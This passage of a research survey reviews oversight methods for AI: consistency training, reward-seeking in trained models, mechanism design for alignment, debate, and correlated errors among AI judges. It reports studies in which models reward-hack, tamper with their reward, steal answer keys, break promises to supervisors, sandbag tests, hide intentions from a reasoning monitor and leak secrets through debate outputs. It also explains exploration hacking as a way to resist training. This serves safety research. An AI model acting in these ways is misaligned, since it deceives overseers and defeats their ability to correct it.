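The other test was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Performance was measured by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random safe sequence gets a better score than a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87. The same kind of probe scored 0.67 on the smaller model.

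To test how methods handle unanswerable questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. They measured what share of the total variation in scores came from within the maths solutions. This share is 50% if the two sets of scores look alike and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster in the middle. No method without labels for the task itself reached 60%, although some were good at the maths. They acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and some methods simply learned to tell the two datasets apart.

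One attempted remedy is an ensemble, which combines many probes in the hope that some of them track truth even if the most salient feature is something else. Another adds an easy labelled task, identifying the larger of two numbers, either to help train a CCS probe or to weight the probes in an ensemble. Some ensembles were the only methods whose answers about factual correctness did not mainly follow political leaning, but neither remedy worked reliably across the tests. Using the easy task also adds the assumption that a feature that identifies the larger number will identify the truth about harder matters.

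The tests favoured the unsupervised probes in one respect, because Canavan and colleagues used known answers to choose which end of each probe meant "true", and chose the layer of activations on which CCS did best on the original maths problems. A developer without an answer key could make neither choice, and might not notice that the method had failed.

### Training a model to agree with itself

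Consistency training changes the model so that its answers agree, for example across several attempts at one question or several wordings of it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied how this affects a model that already behaves badly. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 versions, each with one of four faults:

- reward hacking, or gaming a test instead of doing the task
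- emergent misalignment, or broadly harmful behaviour that results from narrow training, for instance on risky financial advice
- spurious correlations, or judging restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five train the model on its own outputs. One of these samples three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest average probability per token. The other two compare a plain prompt with a version that contains a misleading cue. Bias-augmented training teaches the model to give the same answer to both, and activation training makes its internal activations match.

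| Planted fault | Runs in which the fault shrank (all seven methods) | Change with activation training (points) | Change with bias-augmented training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies between attempts and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. Reward hacking took many forms, while the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. When two models of different sizes wrote the training answers, their outputs differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

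They also prove a result about choosing among answers by score. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the developer trains on the highest-scoring of every three. If sycophantic answers always score higher than honest ones, 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the training set will be sycophantic. If they always score lower, the share will be 0.4³, or 6%. In the experiments, though, an answer's score usually had little to do with whether it showed the fault, so choosing by score can't explain most of the changes.

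In a control experiment, the researchers trained some of the models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no comparison or selection. Reward hacking still fell by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment shrank in 80% of runs. Much of the apparent benefit of consistency may therefore come from further training on the model's own outputs. Sycophancy hardly changed in the control (−0.7 points), but rose by 7.8 points when the model revised its own drafts. This suggests that the consistency methods themselves make sycophancy worse, though the paper reports a significant difference from the control for only one method.

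The sycophancy result also depends heavily on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points on the Llama base models, which had no instruction training, but fell by 0.2 points on the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier researchers had used activation and bias-augmented training to reduce sycophancy, but they started with models that usually answered plain prompts honestly. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic on plain prompts, so training copied the sycophancy. The method spreads whatever the model does on the plain prompt, so it relies on someone knowing that this behaviour is good.

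Results varied widely between runs and may not carry over to larger models. In single runs at 70 billion parameters, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking grew. As a side effect, consistency training also increased compliance scores on a separate benchmark of harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

Africa and Mani did not test scheming or deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims and behaves well for strategic reasons. They expect scheming to be coherent and goal-directed. If it is, their account predicts that consistency training would strengthen it, but there is no direct evidence either way.

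### Does pretraining make falsehoods incoherent?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer the best reason to expect coherence to favour truth. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to all of them together:

log P(*a*₁) + log P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log P(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

A conspiracy theory may be free of contradictions, but it conflicts with much of what the model learned in pretraining, so its probability is low. Most coherent falsehoods would therefore score badly. On this view, the pretraining data supervises methods such as ICM, so they are not really unsupervised.

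The argument works only if pretraining has made the truth more probable than the alternatives. This is plausible when the alternatives contradict much of what people have written, but less plausible when they are common mistakes, or when the training data barely cover the question, as in new research. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that optimising coherence on these unfamiliar questions could do unlimited damage to accuracy. They also leave open whether the pretraining signal is enough to single out one best set of answers.

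Their main theorem is narrower than the argument, because it covers only a method that combines coherence with accuracy on some labelled examples. Among priors for this method, the one closest to the process that generates the right answers gives the best lower bound on accuracy in the worst case. The researchers point out that a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others in typical cases. They conjecture that coherence alone can achieve the same result without the labelled examples, but they give only a heuristic argument for this.

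Even if a model's probabilities are perfect, its most coherent answers aren't always the most accurate. Maximising coherence gives the best chance of getting every answer right, which can mean getting fewer right on average. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 17.5% choose mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries, so mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers. But 35% of people choose mustard for burgers and 35% choose ketchup for fries, compared with 30% who choose mayonnaise for each. Someone guessing a random person's choices would therefore get more answers right on average by saying mustard and ketchup.

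The paper also calls debate an exact case of coherence optimisation. But in the debate it describes, two sides rewrite their arguments in response to each other, with no judge and no reward. The result therefore doesn't apply to debates in which a reward is supposed to make honesty worthwhile.

The experiments are encouraging but small. A model with 0.6 billion parameters scored honest and deceptive maths solutions written by GPT-5. When it scored solutions separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher scores. When it scored groups of solutions on the same topic by how much they helped to predict one another, the honest groups scored higher. GPT-5 was following an instruction to deceive, and the researchers don't know whether the measure would detect a model that had learned deception in training.

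In another experiment, repeatedly revising answers for coherence raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, so it had usually fallen by the end. The researchers recommend stopping early, but a developer needs a way to measure accuracy to know when to stop.

### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency because some faults can't be seen in any single answer. A sycophantic reply may look reasonable until someone asks the same question while expressing the opposite opinion, and the model agrees with that too. The paper proposes a general objective that scores groups of answers according to how the questions are related. For example, two wordings of a question should get the same answer, and learning a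 new fact should change every answer that depends on it.

One argument for scoring consistency is that recognising an inconsistency is easier than writing the right answer, so language models could do much of the checking. That may be true, but someone still has to decide which answers ought to match, and the checking model has to detect when they do. A model can also satisfy the objective by giving the same wrong answer every time.

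Pres and colleagues recognise that consistency isn't enough. A model could avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says nothing useful, so they would combine consistency with ordinary training on examples or human feedback. But that feedback is unreliable on the hardest tasks, which is the problem consistency methods were supposed to avoid. One of their applications, training a model to state how likely it is to be right, needs an outside source of correct answers. They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can increase sycophancy.

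Pres and colleagues also discuss a more speculative risk. Strong pressure to be consistent across many situations might lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, including how developers train and test it. A model with hidden aims could use this representation to anticipate oversight. They reply that consistent models should be easier to audit, and that a model trained to describe its own behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive. This would work only if training had made the model's descriptions faithful, rather than merely consistent with the behaviour the developer can see.

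## Whether trained models respond to the payoff as the theory assumes

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Unlike an employee who works for a bonus, the model receives no payoff, and it doesn't have to want a high score or even have a concept of one.

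Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a well-known boat-racing agent that learned to spin in circles because this earned a high reward. Training had reinforced whatever steering scored well, even though the agent had no concept of reward.

The claim that trained models respond to a payoff therefore combines two assumptions. The motive assumption is that the model puts the payoff ahead of any conflicting goal, and the convergence assumption is that training finds the optimal strategy. Each can partly make up for a failure of the other, since a model that pursues the payoff may find a good strategy that training missed, and a model with the right habits can behave as the theory predicts without pursuing any goal. But habits may not carry over to new situations, and a model that pursues the payoff may give another goal priority.

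### What reinforcement selects for

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly a behaviour spreads under GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, each batch of training raises its weight (on a logarithmic scale) by:

Δθ = κη × π × *Ā*

Here κη is a constant that sets the speed of learning, and *Ā* is the behaviour's average advantage, the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the group average.

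Suppose a model checks its work carefully in 0.1% of attempts, with an advantage of 3, and gives a stock answer in 30% of attempts, with an advantage of 0.1. Multiplying frequency by advantage gives 0.003 for careful checking and 0.03 for the stock answer. The stock answer therefore gains weight ten times as fast at first, even though careful checking scores far better whenever it occurs. A behaviour that never appears gains no weight, however well it would have scored.

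Reinforcement can also strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to predict how a trait will spread from its correlation with reproductive success. With reward substituted for reproductive success, the equation accurately described how features inside a model changed as it trained on school-level maths problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward helped predict whether selection would strengthen or weaken it, but was less useful for predicting by how much. If a debater's honest arguments are also its most confident ones, rewarding its wins will strengthen both honesty and confidence. An analysis of payoffs can't show which trait the model will rely on when its most confident argument isn't honest.

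### When an outside aim outweighs the payoff

Now suppose a model pursues the payoff but also pursues another goal. An honest answer earns 1. The overseer catches 90% of lies, and a caught lie earns nothing. An undetected lie earns 1 and also brings the model an outside gain of *G*. Lying then earns 0.1 × (1 + *G*) on average, which is more than honesty earns if *G* exceeds 9.

If the overseer catches a fraction *c* of lies, the threshold is *c*/(1 − *c*), so catching 99% of lies raises it to 99. But this assumes that the model loses the outside gain when the overseer catches the lie. If the model keeps the gain, perhaps because a flawed system is already in use due to the false report, then at a 90% catch rate lying is worth 0.1 + *G* and is the better choice once *G* exceeds 0.9. Catching 99% of lies would then raise the threshold only to 0.99.

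Raising the payoff, the remedy Miller and colleagues suggested for human reviewers, may do nothing in training. GRPO measures advantages in standard deviations, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves them unchanged. A larger payoff does work on an agent that wants it and knows how large it is. For such an agent, increasing the reward for honesty from 1 to 10 raises the first threshold from 9 to 90.

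A developer could instead reward the model with something it already wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests doing this and withholding the reward if the developer notices the model acting dangerously. It says unintended motivations will quite plausibly take little to satisfy. That seems right for a model that wants high scores, but not for one that wants lasting influence, which a developer couldn't safely give it.

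### Agents with unknown aims and abilities

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, drop the assumption that the designer knows what the agent wants. They also assume that the designer doesn't know what the agent can do or find out. In their model, the agent's total payoff is the value it places on the outcome plus the designer's reward.

Their central restriction is that capabilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited". A model can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, but it can't pass one that is beyond its ability. Models can fake their aims, however, so a misaligned model can pose as an aligned one of equal or lesser ability.

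With this restriction, Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle, a standard result in economics. If the designer can achieve an outcome with some set of rules, she can also achieve it with rules under which the agent does best by reporting its aims and abilities honestly and then following her recommendations. The rules must also deter combined deviations, such as pretending to be weak and then using the hidden ability.

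This lets us work out what rewards can get a model to do. Suppose a model reviews another AI system and reports that it is safe or unsafe. The developer can't check the report, but will release the system if the report says it is safe. The reviewer gains 5 from the release of a safe system and 8 from the release of an unsafe one, perhaps because the unsafe system shares its aims. To get an honest report on an unsafe system, the developer has to offer a bonus of at least 8 for saying "unsafe". But the reviewer would then call safe systems unsafe too, because the bonus is more than the 5 it would gain from their release, so no bonus produces honest reports in both cases.

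If the gains were 8 for a safe system and 5 for an unsafe one, any bonus between 5 and 8 would work. Whether a bonus can work depends on whether the reviewer wants the system released more when it is dangerous than when it is safe. Bergemann and colleagues give a general condition of this kind for any number of actions and types of agent. The problem is also much easier if the truth eventually comes out, because the developer can then pay only for correct reports.

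They apply the same reasoning to sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. The developer tests the model and then decides how much freedom to give it. If more capable models have less biased aims, testing works as well as knowing each model's aims and abilities in advance, because the biased models can't pass the harder tests. But testing is useless if more capable models are more biased, because a strong model can do badly on purpose to get the freedom meant for weaker ones. The developer can then do no better than to give every model the same permissions. The setting is deliberately simple, but the result shows that a test's value can depend on whether more capable models are better or worse aligned.

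Several agents can discipline one another. If their beliefs about each other differ enough, the designer can produce any outcome by scoring each agent's report about the others with a proper scoring rule and setting rewards that cancel whatever the agent would privately gain by deviating. The designer can also let a weak monitor with unknown biases choose the rewards for a stronger model, and limit the monitor's choices so that both do exactly what she wants.

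These results are strong, but they need rewards that are free, unlimited and valuable to the agents. Most of the framework allows agents to have outside aims, but it still adds the reward to those aims as if the agent cared about both. If an agent doesn't care about reward, the designer can only forbid actions, which the framework treats as giving them a reward of minus infinity. The results also show only that good behaviour is one equilibrium, and leave preventing collusion to future work.

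### Do trained models pursue reward?

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is seeking reward. A model trying to do what its developers intend and one trying to score well with its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as having a representation of the grader and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

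Simply describing the grader in the prompt wouldn't work well, because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy of the model learned that graders reward a certain behaviour while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is:

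Grader gap = how often the first copy shows the behaviour − how often the second copy does

A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. Both sets of documents mention the behaviour, so using two copies helps to rule out the possibility that a model shows it simply because the documents mention it.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward completing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. At an earlier stage the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

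The late model had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it read any documents, so nearly all of the change came from learning that graders reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent, which would have lowered both rates.

The trend also appeared with harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap rose during training, while comparisons between other authorities changed little. To check the measure, the researchers tried it on models with known tendencies. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a second cheating model, which seemed to have learned the habit less fully.

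The finding may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two training runs differed in many ways, so it is unclear which difference matters.

The variety of the training may affect whether a model learns to seek reward. In *Physics of RL*'s toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out rare, provided that the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Arguments about why traits spread are currently mostly qualitative, and the researchers want such measurements to provide common ground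 for testing them.

Training in more varied environments could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 training steps evenly among ten environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets 100 steps of reinforcement. With 1,000 environments, it gets one step. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, so it can be reinforced in all 1,000 steps in either case. Training debaters on a wide range of subjects to make them reliable could therefore also make them reward-seekers.

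A model that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards is bad news for most purposes, but incentive-based oversight partly depends on this behavior. Such a model is close to the participant the theory describes, so the o3 results are some evidence that the motive assumption can become more accurate as training continues. The payoff can still fail in several ways.

First, the model responds to its beliefs about the payoff, and those beliefs may be wrong. A debater that expects judges to favour confident answers will give confident answers even under rules that punish confidence.

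A model that pursues a high score may also tamper with the scoring. The theory lists the moves each player can make, but a real model may have others. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model in 80 environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model would tamper with its own reward and steal an answer key. It appeared aligned where there was no clear grader or reward for misbehaving. Honesty would not be this model's best strategy in a debate if it could change the judge's verdict directly.

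Finally, a model may pursue reward only as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing its aims. The grader gap can't distinguish this from wanting reward for its own sake. Some people concluded from o3's written reasoning that it only wanted reward on the current task. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher replies that the right interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations close to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. A model that seeks reward as a means will give it up whenever something else serves its purpose better, like the liar whose outside gain exceeds 9.

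### Honest play in the service of another aim

The liar in that example risks losing the payoff. But if several honest strategies earn the same payoff, a model risks nothing by choosing any of them, so even a very weak aim unrelated to the payoff can determine which one it uses. For example, a debater correctly defending a program as secure might pick the true arguments that also make the judge think well of a particular supplier.

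*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debater with a task objective Φ, such as winning, and a hidden objective Ψ. The debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight on the hidden objective, but considers only strategies that do well enough at the task. If honest debaters are guaranteed to win, that limits Φ but not Ψ.

The worked example is doubly-efficient debate, where the debater has a hidden objective of passing on information unrelated to the question. The debater must state a probability for each step of a computation, and the protocol uses that probability to draw the step's result. Because the judge can only estimate the true probability from a sample, the rules allow small errors. With the most favourable constants, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. When the true probability is 50%, a debater can therefore say 50.1%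 if some secret fact is true and 49.9% if it is false, and still win.

If an observer sees only the results, each one reveals about three millionths of a bit about the secret, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Holland and colleagues show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but revealing most of one bit this way would take hundreds of thousands of rounds. The leak proves that correct verdicts don't rule out hidden aims, but it isn't a practical danger in itself. Ordinary language gives a debater far more freedom in what to mention and how to phrase it. That freedom is the more serious concern, but it is also much harder to measure.

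They also propose a partial remedy, which is to check for discrepancies that persist across a sliding window of rounds. Averaging over many rounds reveals a bias too small to detect in one. The check makes more work for the judge and limits only this type of disclosure.

### Whether training finds the equilibrium

Even a model with no outside aims can learn the wrong strategy. In the earlier example, two models review a technical report. Each earns 2 if both review it honestly, 1 if both return a stock answer, and 0 if they do different things. If both are copies of one model in training, which reviews honestly in a share *x* of its attempts, an honest review earns 2*x* on average and a stock answer earns 1 − *x*.

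Training makes honest reviews more common only if their initial share, *x*, is above one third, because the payoff is 2*x* for an honest review and 1 − *x* for a stock answer. For a model that starts at 30%, these payoffs are 0.6 and 0.7, so reinforcement pushes it towards stock answers, even though the honest equilibrium has twice the payoff. Game theory can identify both equilibria, but which one training reaches depends on the model's initial behaviour.

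In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested convergence in prover-estimator debate, where one model breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. They used questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Both debaters started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger commercial models acted as the judge.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim in each. The researchers updated the estimator every time and the prover every fifth time, in line with the theory's advice to let the estimator adapt faster. Almost nothing improved:

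- The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its calibration fluctuated without getting steadily better.
- The prover's average reward was mostly negative.
- The prover's divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, so training had hardly changed its behaviour.

In a sample debate from a later run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage.

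Guan and Hou conclude that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way gradient-based training works, not from scale or how they implemented the protocol. The main evidence against scale is that models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters didn't learn either.

That evidence is weak because the models had so little training. With an update every five iterations, the original prover had at most 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days and lasted 120 iterations, which would be 24 updates on the same schedule. Testing a larger model with so little training can't establish that size doesn't matter. All three models are also small for a task that involves reading several thousand words and breaking an argument into logical parts. Guan and Hou list the small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations,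 which is hard to reconcile with ruling out scale.

The experiment also departed from the theory in ways that could explain the failure:

| | Theory | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimator's payoff** | Loses whatever the prover gains | Loses points for inaccurate probabilities |
| **Prover's payoff** | Depends on how the estimator's probabilities change, with more weight on later rounds | Rewards exposing the estimator's errors and reaching the correct answer |
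| **Judge's verdict** | Settles the last claim only | Also supplies labels for the subclaims leading to it |
| **Stability** | The conclusion survives a few wrong subclaims | The judge checks the last claim several times and takes a majority vote |

The third departure may have caused much of the damage. A true subclaim can be part of a false argument, so a verdict on the last claim is an unreliable label for the claims above it. Training an estimator on such labels does little to make it accurate. The fourth departure replaces one requirement with another, because repeated checks reduce random errors in the verdict but don't make the argument less sensitive to a wrong subclaim.

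Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents converging to degenerate strategies, but the prover barely moved from its starting point, so it had not converged. The results fit the simpler explanation that the training signal was too noisy and the training too short for the models to learn. If the same small model, trained with the same budget on a direct reward for correct answers, also failed to learn, the problem would not be specific to debate. Guan and Hou describe such a baseline, but their results compare only trained debaters with untrained ones.

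They don't think the experiment refutes prover-estimator debate. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone until it is accurate, and only then training the prover and estimator together. Reinforcement learning can change how debaters behave, as it did in the simpler debates of Kenton and colleagues. Whether it can find the prover-estimator equilibrium is still an open question, and this experiment does little to answer it.

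### Exploration hacking

Training can also miss a strategy because of exploration hacking, in which a model resists a change from training by deliberately avoiding the behaviour that training would reinforce. Under the GRPO formula, a behaviour that never appears gains no weight, however large its payoff.

The model would have to know that it is in training, predict which behaviour would earn a high reward, and avoid that behaviour very consistently. Over 10,000 attempts, a model that slips once in 1,000 will produce about ten examples for training to reinforce, while one that slips once in a million has only about a 1% chance of producing any.

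In a debate, a critic could withhold a certain kind of objection, so the judge could never reward it. In market making, an adversary that withheld an argument would make the prediction look settled. Each scheme might still have the honest equilibrium its designers proved, but training would never reach it.

A model that holds back gives up reward now to influence what it later becomes. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode has no reason to do this, which is one advantage of myopia. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that their cheating model sought reward beyond the episode. Exploration hacking is a greater worry with models that pursue reward as a means to a longer-term aim, which can't yet be identified with the available measurements.

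Selection can produce similar results without any planning. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or remove models when they detect misconduct, the misconduct that survives will be the kind that escapes detection. They cite an experiment in which a model trained against a monitor that read its reasoning learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

Exploration hacking is hard to distinguish from inability, because a model can conceal its abilities (a later section covers proposed checks). A prover that deliberately avoided good arguments could produce the same flat results that Guan and Hou found. Nothing suggests that their 1-billion-parameter model was doing this, but a failure to learn would be harder to interpret in a far more capable model.

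## Whether participants err and act independently

Even a critic that responds to its payoff exactly as the theory assumes will miss an error it shares with the model it checks. If the critic raises no objection, the developer can't tell whether both models are right or both are wrong. The lack of an objection is stronger evidence that the answer is correct when the two models are more independent.

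### Shared mistakes, shared information and coordination

Suppose two models review a program and both report that it is secure when it isn't. They might both be wrong about how a certain function works, which is a shared mistake. They might have relied on the same faulty documentation, in which case each reasoned well from bad information. Or both might have detected the flaw and deliberately hidden it, which is coordination even if they never exchanged a message.

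| | Shared mistakes | Shared information | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | The critic misses the flaw, and the judge accepts what nobody disputes | Mostly helps, unless the information is false | The critic withholds its objection |
| **Market making** | The adversary can't correct the prediction | Helps the adversary find corrections, unless the information is false | The adversary withholds an argument |
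| **Peer prediction** | Participants earn rewards for matching errors | An irrelevant cue can pay more than the truth | Participants settle on what to report |
| **Consistency** | A fixed misconception passes every check | All answers draw on one model's knowledge | The model adjusts its answers to fit a lie |

Debate has conflicting requirements. Prover-estimator debate requires the estimator to have all the prover's knowledge. Two copies of one model with the same documents best meet this condition, but they are also likely to share the most mistakes. In peer prediction, anything the participants share besides the truth is a problem, but prediction markets can tolerate shared information, depending on how the traders' signals combine.

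### The arithmetic of shared error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two overseers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each overseer accepts 25% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, of the time. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors adds 0.25 × 0.1875, or about 4.7 percentage points, for a total of about 10.9%. The second overseer then catches about 56% of the first one's errors instead of 75%.

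Greater accuracy can make up for a lack of independence. If the correlation stays at 0.25 but each overseer's error rate falls from one in four to one in six, the share of false claims that both accept is again 6.25%.

For a larger panel, the usual measure is the effective number of judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, averaging them removes as much random error as averaging this many independent judges:

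*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with a correlation *r* of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent judges (9/4.52). Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 2.3 here.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard with results for 71 models on about 14,000 questions, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

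More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On HELM, a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair, while a shared developer added only 2 points. On the other leaderboard, accuracy mattered less (5 points) than a shared developer (7) or a shared architecture (8).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models had more overlap in their mistakes, using a measure that subtracts the overlap expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers.

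They also asked models to mark written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). In a debate, such a judge might favour whichever debater shared its misconceptions.

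A simpler possible explanation for these results is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two overseers err independently on every claim, but each accepts 5% of the easy false claims and 45% of the hard ones. If half of the false claims are hard, each overseer accepts 25% of them overall, and both accept the same false claim 10.25% of the time, so their errors have a correlation of 0.21.

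*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed leaderboard data with an estimate of each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so he was partly reassessing his own result.

However, the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the method will attribute their shared failures to the difficulty of the questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI models, they found little correlation among them, but found more after adding other developers' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of the questions can explain away any correlation.

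How often overseers err together matters more for oversight than why they do. If two overseers accept the same 10% of false claims, the developer is misled equally often whatever the cause. The cause does affect the choice of remedy, since replacing one overseer won't help with claims that every available model finds hard.

Correlations in forecasting are even harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. These models are well behind current ones. The figure also isn't comparable with the others in this section, because error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception. All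 three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Averaging their forecasts would not have removed this bias.

### What a panel of judges is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 sentence pairs, which 100 people had also labelled, and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44, which gives the two effective judges in the example above.

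On the sentence task, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

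Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the sentences and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs. They compared three leading models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) with five small open-weight models. A mixed panel combined these eight models with three Gemini models.

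| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number of judges doesn't measure how good a panel is. The small models were more independent partly because they made many mistakes of their own. A developer using this test would choose the three leading models, despite their strongly correlated errors. But on a set of safety judgements where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better (71% against 68%).

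An average correlation also doesn't show how often all the judges fail at once. Suppose three judges each accept 25% of false claims, and any two of them both accept 6.25%, so no two judges' errors are correlated. If all three err independently, they will all accept 1.6% of false claims. But the pairwise figures are compatible with any rate from 0 to 6.25%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended maths, coding and science questions, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations implied. The rate of joint failure limits how accurate any method of voting or choosing among the models can be, because no method can select a right answer that none of them gave.

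### Reading activations instead of text

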